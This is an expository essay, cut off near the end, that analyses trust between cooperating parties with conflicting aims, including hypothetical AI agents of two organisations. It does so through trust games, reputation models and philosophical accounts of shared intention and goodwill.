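# Trust as a Basis for Cooperation Between Agents with Conflicting Values or Goals

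## Why joint action without an enforcer can depend on trust

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's choice because you expect them to do their part. Many useful exchanges require somebody to go first. A lender hands over money before the borrower repays it, and a farmer helps with a neighbour's harvest months before needing help in return. If a court or some other authority can enforce the bargain, whoever goes first has recourse if the other side doesn't do its part. Without such an authority, the exchange may never happen, even though both sides would have gained from it.

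Cooperating without an enforcer is harder when the parties' interests or values conflict. Their interests conflict when they want larger shares of the same goods, as when a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. Their values conflict when they disagree about what is good or right, as two charities might over whether to publish research that could also help a poisoner. A better split of the money can settle the haggling, but it would do much less to satisfy a charity that thinks publication is wrong.

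### One project, two organisations

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Suppose the agents of two organisations are planning a joint project. The first agent can commit 10 units of its principal's money, which the second agent can turn into 30 using its organisation's equipment. The second agent then either returns 15 or keeps all 30. If the first agent commits nothing, its principal keeps its 10 units and the second organisation gets nothing.

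This is a trust game. The first agent, called the trustor, makes itself vulnerable, and the outcome then depends on what the second agent, called the trustee, does.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last move. Once the first agent has committed its 10, the second agent holds 30. If the second agent cares only about its principal's money, it will keep all 30 rather than 15. The first agent can predict this, so it keeps its 10 rather than commit it and end with 0. The organisations finish with 10 and 0 when they could have had 15 each.

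A promise does not help, because it does not change the payoffs. The second agent may announce beforehand that it will return 15, but when the time comes to pay, it still does better by keeping 30 than by keeping 15. A first agent that reasons backwards from that choice will therefore give the promise no weight.

This argument assumes that the agents meet once, that both know the payoffs, and that the first agent is certain the second wants only money. It depends most on the last assumption. People who play such games for cash often send something anyway, and in real life a trustor is seldom certain whether the other side is selfish.

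### When trusting is worth the risk

When the first agent is unsure what the second will do, its problem resembles a gambler's. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman described a potential trustor as weighing the same three things as someone deciding whether to place a bet: the possible loss, the possible gain and the chance of winning. Coleman later devoted a chapter of *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990) to relations of trust.

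Write G for what the trustor gains if the trustee honours the trust, L for what it loses if the trustee betrays it, and p for the probability that the trustee honours it. Trusting changes the trustor's expected holdings by

pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive when p/(1 − p) is greater than L/G, which is the form in which Coleman stated the rule. Rearranged, it becomes

p > L/(G + L).

In the example, the first agent stands to gain 5 (it puts in 10 and gets back 15) or lose 10, so the probability must exceed 10/15, or two thirds. If the second agent had offered to return 20, the gain would be 10 and the threshold would fall to one half. An offer of 11 would raise it to about 91 per cent.

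The second agent's temptation, the extra 15 it gets by keeping everything, is not in the formula and affects the decision only through p. A trustor that knows how large the temptation is will presumably lower its estimate of p. The rule also assumes, as Coleman said, that the trustor is neither averse to risk nor drawn to it. An organisation that could not survive losing 10 units would want better odds than two in three.

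One of Coleman's cases shows how sure a person may need to be before trusting someone. On a Friday afternoon a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, needing £200,000 within half an hour because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his repaired ship without payment. The manager of the bank's Norwegian department arranged the money within minutes, without a contract or any other paperwork. Hambros could lose £200,000 and stood to gain only some future business. If that business had been worth £10,000, the manager would have needed to be more than 95 per cent sure of repayment. Merchant bankers can be that sure because they spend their careers collecting information about people who might ask them for money. For Coleman, information generally serves trust in this way, by moving the estimated probability that the other party will prove trustworthy well away from the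 point where the decision could go either way.

The farmer in another of Coleman's examples, who baled a stranger's hay before the rain came and asked only for the cost of the fuel, surely needed less trust to act. The farmer risked an afternoon and some wear on the machine for the prospect of help at some later date.

### The trust game and two of its relatives

Writers on cooperation often use the prisoner's dilemma as their standard case, and sometimes the stag hunt. Both require different things of the players than the trust game does, and small changes to the two-organisation example turn it into either one.

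In a simple prisoner's dilemma, two organisations each start with 10, and their agents choose at the same time whether to send it to the other organisation, which would receive 30. Each organisation ends with 30 if both agents send and 10 if neither does. If only one sends, the sender's organisation ends with nothing and the other with 40.

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to bring down a stag. In this version, each of two agents can commit 10 to a joint project. If both commit, each receives 15. An agent that commits alone receives nothing, while one that holds back keeps its 10 whatever the other does.

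| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 15 and 15 | 0 for the first agent, 30 for the second | 10 and 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 30 and 30 | 0 for the one that sends, 40 for the other | 10 and 10 |
| Stag hunt | 15 and 15 | 0 for the one that commits, 10 for the other | 10 and 10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 40 rather than 30 if the other sends its 10, and 10 rather than 0 if the other keeps it. Confidence that the other will cooperate is therefore not enough reason to cooperate. Each side is both trustor and trustee, so cooperation requires each to expect the other to forgo a gain and to be willing to forgo one itself.

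In the trust game, these jobs fall to different parties. *The Trust Paradox*, by the economist Harvey James (2001), analyses a similar game as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma, in which only the trustee gains by defecting whatever the other party does. The trustor would cooperate if it expected the trustee to do the same. The trustee's payoffs suggest it will defect, so that expectation has to come from trust.

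In the stag hunt, neither agent is tempted to hold back if the other commits, because committing then yields 15 and holding back yields 10. The only reason to hold back is doubt that the other will commit. The payoffs happen to give the same threshold as before, so an agent should commit only if it puts the chance of the other committing above two thirds. But this doubt is milder, and talk can do much to remove it, because an agent that announces it will commit gains nothing by luring the other in and then staying out. In the trust game, a dishonest second agent could say the same thing in order to get 30.

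So it matters which of these games two parties are in, and negotiators may disagree about that too. A party that mistakes a trust game for a stag hunt will accept assurances it has little reason to believe.

### Why there may be no enforcer

An enforcer is a party that can detect breaches of an agreement and make them unprofitable. With a good one, the two organisations hardly need trust. In James's version of the game, an enforceable contract makes cooperation an equilibrium if the penalty for exploiting the trustor exceeds what the trustee gains by it, and if monitoring the trustee and proving a breach costs the trustor less than cooperation is worth to it. In the example, the court must be able to take more than 15 from the second organisation, and the first must be able to monitor the second and prove a breach for less than 5. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues in *Trust and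 Cooperation* (2022) that voluntary cooperation means accepting the risk of being exploited by one's partners, and that a credible threat of punishment removes this risk but makes the cooperation coerced.

Often one or the other condition fails, most clearly when the parties share no common authority. States have no court above them that can compel payment, and when two companies are in different countries, a judgment won in one country may be unenforceable in the other.

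Contracts are also incomplete, because nobody can specify in advance what each side owes in every situation that may arise in a long project. A party can take advantage of the situations nobody foresaw without breaking the contract's terms. Suppose that the first agent's 10 units turn into 18 rather than 30. The contract may have no rule for dividing 18.

Third-party enforcement, as James points out, requires conduct that others can observe and verify. The second agent may report that the project yielded only 18 because the market turned. That may be true, or the agent may have put its best effort into something else, or it may be hiding the other 12. The first agent might know which from long experience of the business and still be unable to prove it to a judge. Where enforcement costs money, a trustor that has already lost its stake may also find it cheaper to drop the matter than to pursue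 it, and a clever trustee will have foreseen this. James's contracts therefore leave the bad outcome as a second equilibrium alongside the good one.

Artificial agents have one more possible enforcer, the person who builds them. A single designer who writes every agent in a system can build in the rules so that no agent can break them. *Trust and Norms for Interaction* (Luck, Munroe and colleagues, 2004) describes large open systems that have no such designer. Different people design the agents with different objectives, and nobody can exercise fine-grained control over all of them. Each agent then decides whether to comply with a rule, given what it is trying to achieve. The paper is much older than today's AI agents, but its point still applies because it concerns who controls the agents, not how clever they are.

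Luck and colleagues add that a punishment works only if it damages something the offender wants. Exclusion from a club, for example, does not worry someone who never cared to belong. This limit matters especially when parties have different values. An enforcer with ample powers over people who want money and a good name may have very little influence over an agent that wants neither, and would need to know what that agent does want before it could set a penalty. Luck and colleagues also argue that more enforcement is not always better, because when most agents mean well, strict control gets in the way of dealings that would have gone smoothly.

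Joint action requires trust when one party must commit itself before it can check what the other does, the other could benefit from not doing its part, and no third party will reliably remedy the failure.

### Acting together for different reasons

Two parties with opposed aims might manage a single exchange but be unable to act together over months and through many small decisions. Philosophers of action have worked out in some detail what acting together involves.

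The philosopher Michael Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, begins with two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside at the same pace. All three avoid collisions. Each may be doing what suits them best given what the others are doing, and all three may know this, so that their behavior is an equilibrium in the game-theoretic sense. But the stranger is not walking together with the other two, and might want to thwart them but lack the means.

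On Bratman's account, the pair have a shared intention that the stranger lacks, built out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. Each intends that the two of them walk. Each intends that this come about partly through the other's own intention, which rules out dragging the other along by force. Each also intends that their detailed plans mesh. If two people are going to New York and one means to drive while the other means to take the train, they need to resolve the difference, and tricking the other onto the train is not a way of resolving it together. Bratman adds some readiness to help, intentions that persist only while the other's do, responsiveness to each other, and common knowledge of all these conditions. He offers them as sufficient for shared intention and allows that other structures might also suffice.

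Nothing on that list requires the partners to have the same ultimate goal. Abe Roth, in *Proprietary Reasons and Joint Action* (2020), quotes a later passage in which Bratman imagines two people who share an intention to paint a house, one because the colour is ugly and the other to get rid of mildew. Each may know that the other's reason is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example closer to a conflict of values, in which representatives of rival parties can pass a law together although each acts on considerations that the other finds unacceptable. There is presumably some limit, because it is doubtful that two partners share an intention if one takes part mainly to gain control over the other.

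The philosopher Raimo Tuomela, however, held that joint action in the full sense requires a group reason that each member acts on as a member. Theorists of "team reasoning" reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They describe people who ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what you will do?", and they identify collective intentions with the intentions this reasoning produces. Roth points out the surprising implication that, on that view, someone who joins in for a private reason is not really acting jointly. Two organisations with opposed purposes could then trade favours but not act jointly in the full sense.

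The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because an outcome of 15 each is worth having, and the first agent's 10 units are equally at risk, whatever one calls the agents' conduct. Tuomela also conceded that people often act on group and private reasons at once. Bratman's account seems the better guide to coalitions and joint ventures, because their members rarely agree on why they are taking part.

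Partners don't need a common purpose, then, but they still have to rely on each other. Alonso (2016) argues in *A Dual Aspect Theory of Shared Intention* that mutual reliance is a necessary part of any shared intention. The argument starts from a limit on what anyone can intend. Nobody can intend to win a lottery, because the intention does nothing to settle whether they win. A dancer who intends that a couple dance the tango on Saturday faces a similar obstacle, since whether they dance also depends on the partner. The dancer overcomes it by taking the partner's intention as given and planning on that basis.

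Alonso thinks that relying on a partner does not require a belief about what the partner intends, as Bratman had suggested. The dancer may reasonably buy two tickets before an indecisive partner has answered the invitation, provided that the evening matters enough and there is no good evidence that the partner will refuse. That seems right about tickets, but how much evidence reliance needs depends on what one stands to lose. The same rule would be a poor one for the first agent, which needs a better than two-in-three chance that its partner will cooperate before it gives up its 10 units. A mere lack of evidence of bad faith does not establish that chance.

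Alonso also argues that when two people openly rely on each other, each strengthens the other's reliance and so normally acquires a moral obligation to protect the other from the resulting losses, such as wasted time and money. Bratman agrees that obligations usually accompany acting together but denies that they are essential to it. For example, two admirers of Ayn Rand might sing a duet after each has declared that neither is obliged to keep singing. Whoever is right, an obligation without an enforcer protects the first agent only to the extent that the second is disposed to honor it.

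### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust differs from this kind of reliance because it leaves one open to betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* illustrates the difference with an alarm clock. People rely on the clock and may be disappointed or even furious when it fails to ring, but it has not betrayed them. The first agent relies on its network connection to carry the payment, but it needs something different from the second agent, because the second agent will have the 30 units and can choose what to do with them.

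Can we trust an AI agent itself, or only the people behind it? The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, restricts trust to things with wills, whereas we can only rely on machinery. She counts artificial agents among the possible cases, along with firms and government bodies. Present AI agents may or may not have wills in the relevant sense, but the first organisation is exposed to the second agent's choice either way.

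Trust is usually a three-place relation: A trusts B to do X. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after one's daughter. Some philosophers think that trust in a person, with no task attached, comes first. An infant trusts its mother without having any particular X in mind. The three-place form is the useful one for parties with conflicting aims. The first organisation may trust the second agent to return 15 units but not trust it with customer records. Each X has its own possible gain and loss, and so its own threshold for trust.

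Trust is the trustor's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, who must be both competent and motivated to do what the trustor trusts it to do. Either can exist without the other, and both mismatches cause losses. If the first agent trusts an untrustworthy partner, it loses 10 units. If it withholds trust because it cannot tell that the second agent would have returned 15, the first forgoes a gain of 5 units and the second a gain of 15. A trustworthy party therefore has a strong interest in being recognisable as trustworthy.

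The probability p depends on both the second agent's competence and its motivation. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the second agent can carry out its side of the project, and a 70 per cent chance that it will pay if it succeeds. If it fails, the first agent gets nothing back. The chance that 15 units come back is then 63 per cent, just under two thirds, so the first agent should keep its money, even though it would probably describe its partner as able and fairly honest. Competence is generally easier to estimate than motivation, from a record of past work. Theorists disagree about motivation. Some ask only whether keeping its word serves the trustee's own interests, while others look for goodwill towards the trustor or a commitment that the trustee has taken on.

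## The view that trust is a judgement about the other party's interests

People tend to keep their word to those they want to go on dealing with. A supplier who hopes for next year's order delivers this year's on time, and the buyer can count on that without thinking the supplier kind or principled. In the 1980s and 1990s, several economists and social scientists built on this observation an account of trust in which a trustor decides whether to trust by estimating what the trustee will find worthwhile.

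### Probability, reputation and encapsulated interest

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the barest version of this view in 1988, in *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations*, a collection he edited. He defined trust as "a particular level of a subjective probability" (quoted in Furlong, *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*). This probability, the p in Coleman's betting rule, is the trustor's estimate, made before they can monitor the other agent's action, that the agent will perform it. The trustor's own choice depends on that action. Calling someone trustworthy means that the probability is high enough to make cooperating with them worth considering.

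The definition leaves open where the number comes from. In *Trust as a Commodity*, the economist Partha Dasgupta (1988), one of Gambetta's contributors, looked to incentives and reputation. Dasgupta argued that knowing a person's disposition is not enough, because circumstances matter too. With the wrong incentives, "even a trustworthy person can be relied upon to be untrustworthy" (quoted in Furlong). Dasgupta treated reputation as a capital asset that people invest in because it brings them business later. Honest and dishonest people both do this, and both may behave honestly for a time, though for different reasons.

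The political scientist Russell Hardin was more specific about the incentive. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), in a passage reproduced by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest". I trust you because I think you "value the continuation of our relationship" and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account; "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests". This requires more than compatible aims, which two hunters who both want a stag have even if they never meet again. By contrast, the second agent in the two-organisation example would like to keep all 30 units, and it returns 15 only because it wants the first agent to come back with another 10.

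This view is attractive for parties whose values conflict because it allows them to trust each other without liking each other, sharing a purpose or agreeing about what is right. Interests are also easier to investigate than goodwill, which is hard to observe from outside. An organisation can often find out how much business a partner expects from it, whether that partner has others waiting, and how long both are likely to stay in the field.

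### How much future is enough

In *A Matter of Trust*, Dasgupta (2011) sets two conditions for people to trust one another's promises. At every stage, it must be in each party's interest to keep its word if the others do, and each party must believe that the others will keep theirs. A promise that meets the first condition is self-enforcing.

In the single deal described earlier, the second agent's promise fails that test. Suppose instead that the deal repeats with no fixed end. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit received in the next round; it can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. The first agent commits 10 each round but stops permanently after the first betrayal, a policy game theorists call "grim".

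If the second agent always honours the deal, it earns 15 now, 15δ from the next round, 15δ² from the one after that, and so on, which adds up to 15/(1 − δ). If it betrays the first agent, it gets 30 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring the deal is at least as good when

15/(1 − δ) ≥ 30,

which means δ ≥ 1/2. So the second agent keeps its word if there is at least an even chance of another deal each time. No milder punishment could achieve this with a lower δ, because the first agent can do nothing worse to its partner than refuse all further business.

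Dasgupta's own example has a higher threshold. A patron advances $4,000 of raw material to a client, who turns it into goods that only the patron can sell, for $8,000. They agree on shares that leave each $1,000 a year better off than working apart. Once the patron holds the goods, he can keep all the proceeds and make $4,000. If the client then never works for him again, honesty is more profitable only if the yearly risk that the opportunity will disappear, which Dasgupta writes as r, is below one third. In the notation used above, δ must be above 3/4. The threshold is higher because cheating brings four times a year's honest profit, compared with twice in the two-organisation example.

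A drought or a civil war can push r past one third, and the partnership then collapses although neither person's character has changed. Dasgupta also shows how other relationships can rescue it. Suppose the patron has a second client, whom he could cheat for a gain of $3,000 and who also brings him $1,000 a year. On its own, that partnership survives any r below one half. If the two clients agree that both will leave when he cheats either, he must weigh a gain of $7,000 against the loss of $2,000 a year, and he stays honest towards both as long as r is below 40 per cent. If r is 37 per cent, for example, the first client can work for him only because the second would also leave if he cheated the first.

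None of this guarantees cooperation. However much both sides value the future, if each expects the other to cheat, neither will start, and each will have been right to hold back. Dasgupta found this "a surprising and disturbing fact about social life". It is also a problem for the view, because two pairs of organisations could face identical payoffs, and one pair might trade for decades while the other never made a deal. Interests determine whether trust can last, but the parties need another source, such as history or custom, for the belief that starts it.

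### When breaches go unnoticed

So far the first agent has always known when its partner cheated. Dasgupta also assumes this, but it is often false. Suppose the second organisation owes its return in work rather than money, say a set of test results worth 15 units, and the first agent notices worthless results only with probability q. It ends the relationship if it notices and otherwise continues as before.

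Write V for the value of honouring every deal, 15/(1 − δ). By cheating once the second agent gets 30 now and, with probability 1 − q, still has the relationship to look forward to. It therefore stays honest when

V ≥ 30 + (1 − q)δV.

Putting 15/(1 − δ) in place of V, multiplying through by (1 − δ) and dividing by 15 gives 1 ≥ 2 − δ − qδ, or

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If δ is the probability of another deal, the pair can expect 1/(1 − δ) deals, including the present one. At the bound, this number is 1 + 1/q.

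| Chance of noticing a breach (q) | Lowest discount factor that keeps the trustee honest | Expected number of deals at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 5 |

If the chance of noticing were one in a hundred, the two would need to expect about 101 deals, and if there were no chance, no number of deals would be enough.

The first agent can raise q by paying for inspections, but this reduces its gain. Furlong reports John Humphrey and Hubert Schmitz's version of Coleman's rule, which subtracts the cost of safeguards from the trustor's gain. An inspection costing 1 unit cuts the first agent's gain from 5 to 4, which raises the probability of honest dealing it requires from 67 to 71 per cent. A trustor that was only just willing to go ahead will now refuse, unless the inspection raises the actual probability by at least as much.

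The derivation also assumes that the first agent never mistakes honest work for cheating. If it sometimes does, grim will eventually end a good partnership. Dasgupta notes that in poor villages, where people have few alternatives to their long-term relationships, sanctions usually start small and grow with repeated offences. Villagers treat a single lapse as an error or a test of whether anyone is watching.

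### When both sides know which deal is the last

Now suppose the two organisations agree on exactly 100 deals. In the hundredth, the second agent has no future business to protect, so it keeps all 30. The first agent foresees this and refuses the hundredth deal. But then the second agent has no future business to protect in the ninety-ninth either, so the first agent refuses that one too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, so two perfectly selfish agents who know the end date would never make the first one.

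People playing such games do better than that. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed why even selfish players might cooperate. The unravelling depends on each player being certain that the other is selfish. If players have a little doubt about each other's options, motives or behaviour, a selfish player has a reason to act like a cooperative one.

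The same idea works in the trust game. Suppose the first agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the second is honest by nature and will always return 15, and a 95 per cent chance that it is selfish. If the second agent ever keeps all 30, it reveals that it is selfish and gets no more business. For simplicity, let the first agent judge each deal on its own, and let neither agent discount the future.

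A selfish partner will cheat in the last deal, so the first agent goes ahead only if it thinks the partner is at least 2/3 likely to be honest. In the deal before that, a selfish partner may return the money in order to be trusted once more. Suppose it does so just often enough that a return raises the first agent's estimate of its honesty from m to 2/3. By Bayes' rule, the overall probability of a return is then m divided by 2/3. The first agent needs that probability to be at least 2/3 too, so it will go ahead if m is at least 4/9. Each earlier deal multiplies the required estimate by another 2/3. With eight deals to go, the requirement is (2/3)⁸, or about 3.9 per cent, so the first agent's estimate of 5 per cent is enough.

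In a series of 100 deals, then, a selfish second agent always returns the money in the first 92. It starts to cheat in the last eight, at first only occasionally. In a longer series, it would still cheat only in the last eight deals.

But the first agent learns nothing from those 92 good deals about whether its partner is honest or selfish, because either kind would have behaved the same way. Its estimate is still 5 per cent when the ninety-third begins. A spotless record is good evidence of how the partner will behave while plenty of business remains, but very poor evidence of how it will behave when little remains.

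Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory in the laboratory. In each of eight rounds, one player decided whether to lend and another whether to repay. Most borrowers earned more by reneging, but the experimenters gave a few of them payoffs that made repaying the better choice. The theory predicts that even the other borrowers will repay early on and renege more often towards the end, and the players did roughly this. Where they departed from the prediction, they acted as though there were a further chance, of about 17 per cent, that a borrower who would earn more by reneging would repay anyway. Camerer and Weigelt called this belief a "homemade prior" because the players had brought it with them.

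Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that the reputation model predicted play well. People cooperated more in a repeated game than in single encounters, and more in its early rounds than in its late ones. However, the model fits groups better than individuals. In a similar experiment, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) found that only about a quarter of the subjects played as reputation-builders should. The theory has also wrongly predicted the direction in which borrowers respond to changes in their payoffs.

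Partners often don't know which deal will be their last, and this helps them cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. A firm that announces when it will leave a market loses this advantage.

### Strangers with a record

Many useful deals are between parties who will never meet again. The threat of losing future business can still deter a breach if news of it would reach the trustee's later partners. The bound derived above then applies, with q now meaning the chance that a breach becomes public and every later trustor refuses to deal.

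Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when I help you and somebody else later helps me because I did. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled a population in which pairs meet once and one member can help the other at a loss to itself. Each individual's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and others look at the score before deciding whether to help it. Cooperation can survive if the probability of knowing a partner's record exceeds the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

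A simple version of the argument uses the figures from the prisoner's dilemma above, where sending 10 units gives the receiver 30. Suppose everyone helps unless they know that the other party has refused help in the past. Someone who follows this rule receives 30 for every 10 they give, a net gain of 20. Someone who never helps gives nothing and receives 30 only from those who don't know their record. If q is the probability that the other party knows it, they receive 30(1 − q) on average. Helping is the better strategy if 20 is more than 30(1 − q), which means q must exceed 10/30, or one third.

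Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein pointed out in 2001 that simple scores give a selfish individual no reason to punish cheats, because refusing to help a cheat lowers one's own score. A community also needs to know why somebody refused, which is harder to pass on than the fact that they did.

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They shipped goods to agents in distant ports who could easily lie about the prices they got. The economic historian Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the merchants solved this problem collectively by sharing news and refusing to employ any agent who had cheated one of them. Around 1055, for example, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's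 money. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) re-examined the letters and disagreed with Greif. They found that the Maghribis used courts and went into business with outsiders, and they argued that none of Greif's examples shows that such a coalition existed. Greif defended his original reading the same year. Both sides accept that the merchants cared about their reputations. But if the merchants could also turn to courts, their case cannot show that reputation works without an enforcer, which is what later writers have usually cited it for.

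Online markets allow a cleaner test. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established seller of vintage postcards sell matched lots, some under his usual name and some under new identities with almost no history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more for lots sold under his usual name. This premium, about $4 on a $50 lot, is a direct measure of the return on reputation, which Dasgupta treats as a capital asset.

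A second part of the experiment fits the theory less well. One or two negative ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. Perhaps buyers already discount newcomers so heavily that a complaint lowers the price little further. If so, a cheat loses little by dropping a damaged name and starting again under a new one, and reputation mainly keeps established sellers honest, because they have a price premium to protect.

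*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015) offers some evidence against the worry that scores and ratings replace trust with surveillance. In one of its studies, a survey experiment, people became more trusting and more trustworthy after recalling their eBay feedback scores. The paper attributes the effect to how diffuse this kind of enforcement is, which lets people still see good conduct as a sign of good character.

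### Whether calculated risk deserves the name of trust

The economist Oliver Williamson accepted most of this analysis but objected to the word "trust". In *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993), he went through Coleman's cases, including the shipowner and the farmer, and found only people taking well-judged risks. If the banker lent because the odds were good, saying that he also trusted the shipowner adds nothing and may mislead. Williamson would keep the word for close personal relations, in which people do not monitor each other and readily forgive lapses. In business, he found it "mind-boggling to contemplate the absence of calculativeness" (quoted in Furlong).

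Gambetta and Coleman can reply that "trust" names a distinct kind of risk. The banker's risk depended on another person's choice, which promises, reputations and threats can influence, unlike a storm at sea. That seems enough to justify a separate word, and the mathematics would change little if everyone adopted Williamson's vocabulary.

A deeper form of the complaint is that a single probability cannot capture everything a trustor needs to know. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that a trustor needs a theory of the trustee's mind, a structure of beliefs and goals from which the probability is derived. For example, a partner that is 90 per cent likely to be able to deliver and 70 per cent likely to be willing is as likely to deliver as one that is 70 per cent likely to be able and 90 per cent likely to be willing. A larger penalty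 might help with the first partner, but it would not help with the second, which needs better equipment.

Some writers doubt that trustors could do the calculation. Cugueró-Escofet and Rosanas (2019), in *Trust under bounded rationality*, argue that trust without calculation makes sense because human reasoning has limits. Furlong borrows an example from the economist Shaun Hargreaves-Heap to show that greater reasoning power would not always help. Two drivers approach a junction, and what each should do depends on what the other expects. They can calculate for ever without reaching an answer, but a shared rule to give way to traffic from the right settles the matter. This is another case of Dasgupta's problem of many equilibria. The calculating trustor can take the rule as a fact and work out p from it, but only after somebody has established the rule.

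### Reliable or trustworthy?

Philosophers tend to object instead that the view describes people who are merely reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His conduct is predictable, but few would call him trustworthy. If the women know his reasons, he can disappoint them without betraying them.

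Hardin could agree, because this employer doesn't want to continue the relationship. In the entry's revised case, the employer wants the women to stay, mainly so that he can have sexual fantasies about them, and treats them well enough to keep them. He has encapsulated some of their interests in his own, but he still seems untrustworthy.

Hardin's definition can accommodate this case because it covers only the trustor's interests "in the relevant matter". The women might reasonably trust this man to pay them on time but have no grounds for trusting him to respect them. Limiting trust to one matter works when the task is clearly defined, as returning 15 units is. It works less well over a long project, when situations arise that the contract doesn't cover and the trustor needs a partner who will notice harms that nobody thought to list. A partner who only wants more business will avoid the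 harms that the trustor is likely to discover, but may not avoid others.

The philosopher Lawrence Becker went further and held that trust of this calculating kind is in the end indistinguishable from knowledge and power. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a book that Hardin edited, replies that Becker over-simplifies considerably. The two-organisation example supports that reply. The first agent has some knowledge of what its partner wants and some power over the partner, since it can withhold future business. But it still hands over 10 units that it may not get back, and the partner decides what happens to them.

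### Hidden breaches and partners no longer needed

The incentives Hardin relies on can disappear. The second organisation might raise its own capital and stop needing the first, or a single deal might be large enough to outweigh all future business. If δ is 0.9, future dealings of the usual size are worth 135 units to the second agent (0.9 × 15/0.1), far more than the 15 it could gain by cheating today. In a deal ten times the usual size, it could gain 150, so it would cheat. Splitting the large deal into ten ordinary ones would remove the danger, if the project can be divided.

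Someone who holds the view would reply that these warnings are correct and don't count against it. It is a mistake to trust a partner that no longer needs you and whose work you can't check, and you could lose money by doing so. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A party that has outgrown one partner may still need the good opinion of others, as the client's ally in Dasgupta's example shows. But people sometimes keep promises even when nobody would find out if they broke them and no future business depends on it. A trustor who could recognise such people would gain from deals that a judgement about interests alone rules out.

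If trust exists only where each side values a continuing relationship, it must be fairly rare, because nobody can have such a relationship with more than a small number of people. Hardin later accepted this in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), written with Karen Cook and Margaret Levi. They argue that most cooperation in large modern societies rests on institutions that make people dependable, such as law, professional regulation and the internal rules of organisations. For example, a patient can take a prescription to an unknown pharmacist without knowing anything about the pharmacist's interest in the patient. If they are right, societies that want more cooperation should generally work on their institutions and worry less about a decline in trust.

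Agents without a common enforcer have fewer such institutions to fall back on. Dasgupta also recognised reasons to believe a promise other than incentives. Besides punishment by the state and by the community, he lists affection between the parties and a settled disposition to be honest. For a person with that disposition, a promise is a commitment, and guilt or shame makes it harder to break. In practice, though, he thought a trustor has trouble telling how strong this disposition is in any given person.

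## The view that trust rests on goodwill or commitment

Many philosophers think that a trustor who only works out what the other party will find worthwhile is not trusting them. Their main evidence is how people react when someone they relied on does not do what they expected. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down. A friend who had promised to wake you and slept in would have let you down, even if you had thought they were quite likely to oversleep.

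Kant's neighbours expected only that he would appear on time, so his absence would merely have proved their forecast wrong. People who feel betrayed had also expected something of the other person's motives, perhaps that the person would care about them, take account of their dependence, or stand by an undertaking. Philosophers disagree about which of these matters, and the answer affects when trust is possible. Goodwill or a sense of commitment might give a partner a reason to be honest when the prospect of future business does not, as when nobody would notice a breach or the partner is about to leave the market.

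### Relying on someone's goodwill

For Baier, to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits, fear or greed. She imagines shoppers who learn that somebody is poisoning food in the shops. They may keep buying it because security guards deter poisoners and a shopkeeper who wants profits will take precautions. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also think he would rather not harm them. People often rely on goodwill and other motives at once, so Baier's view is compatible with most of what Hardin observed about business partners.

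The goodwill can be slight. Baier thought that soldiers who lay down their arms and raise a white flag trust their enemies not to fire, and that British burglars and policemen once trusted each other not to carry deadly weapons. As a first approximation, she defined trust as accepting that other people could show you ill will or indifference, while not expecting them to.

Goodwill matters most when the trustee has discretion. Baier models trust on entrusting, in which A leaves something valuable in B's care and B has some freedom in how to look after it. In a long project, B will face choices that nobody foresaw, and A needs B to make them with A's concerns in mind. But kindness alone does not ensure this. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however well she meant, because nobody put the walls in her care.

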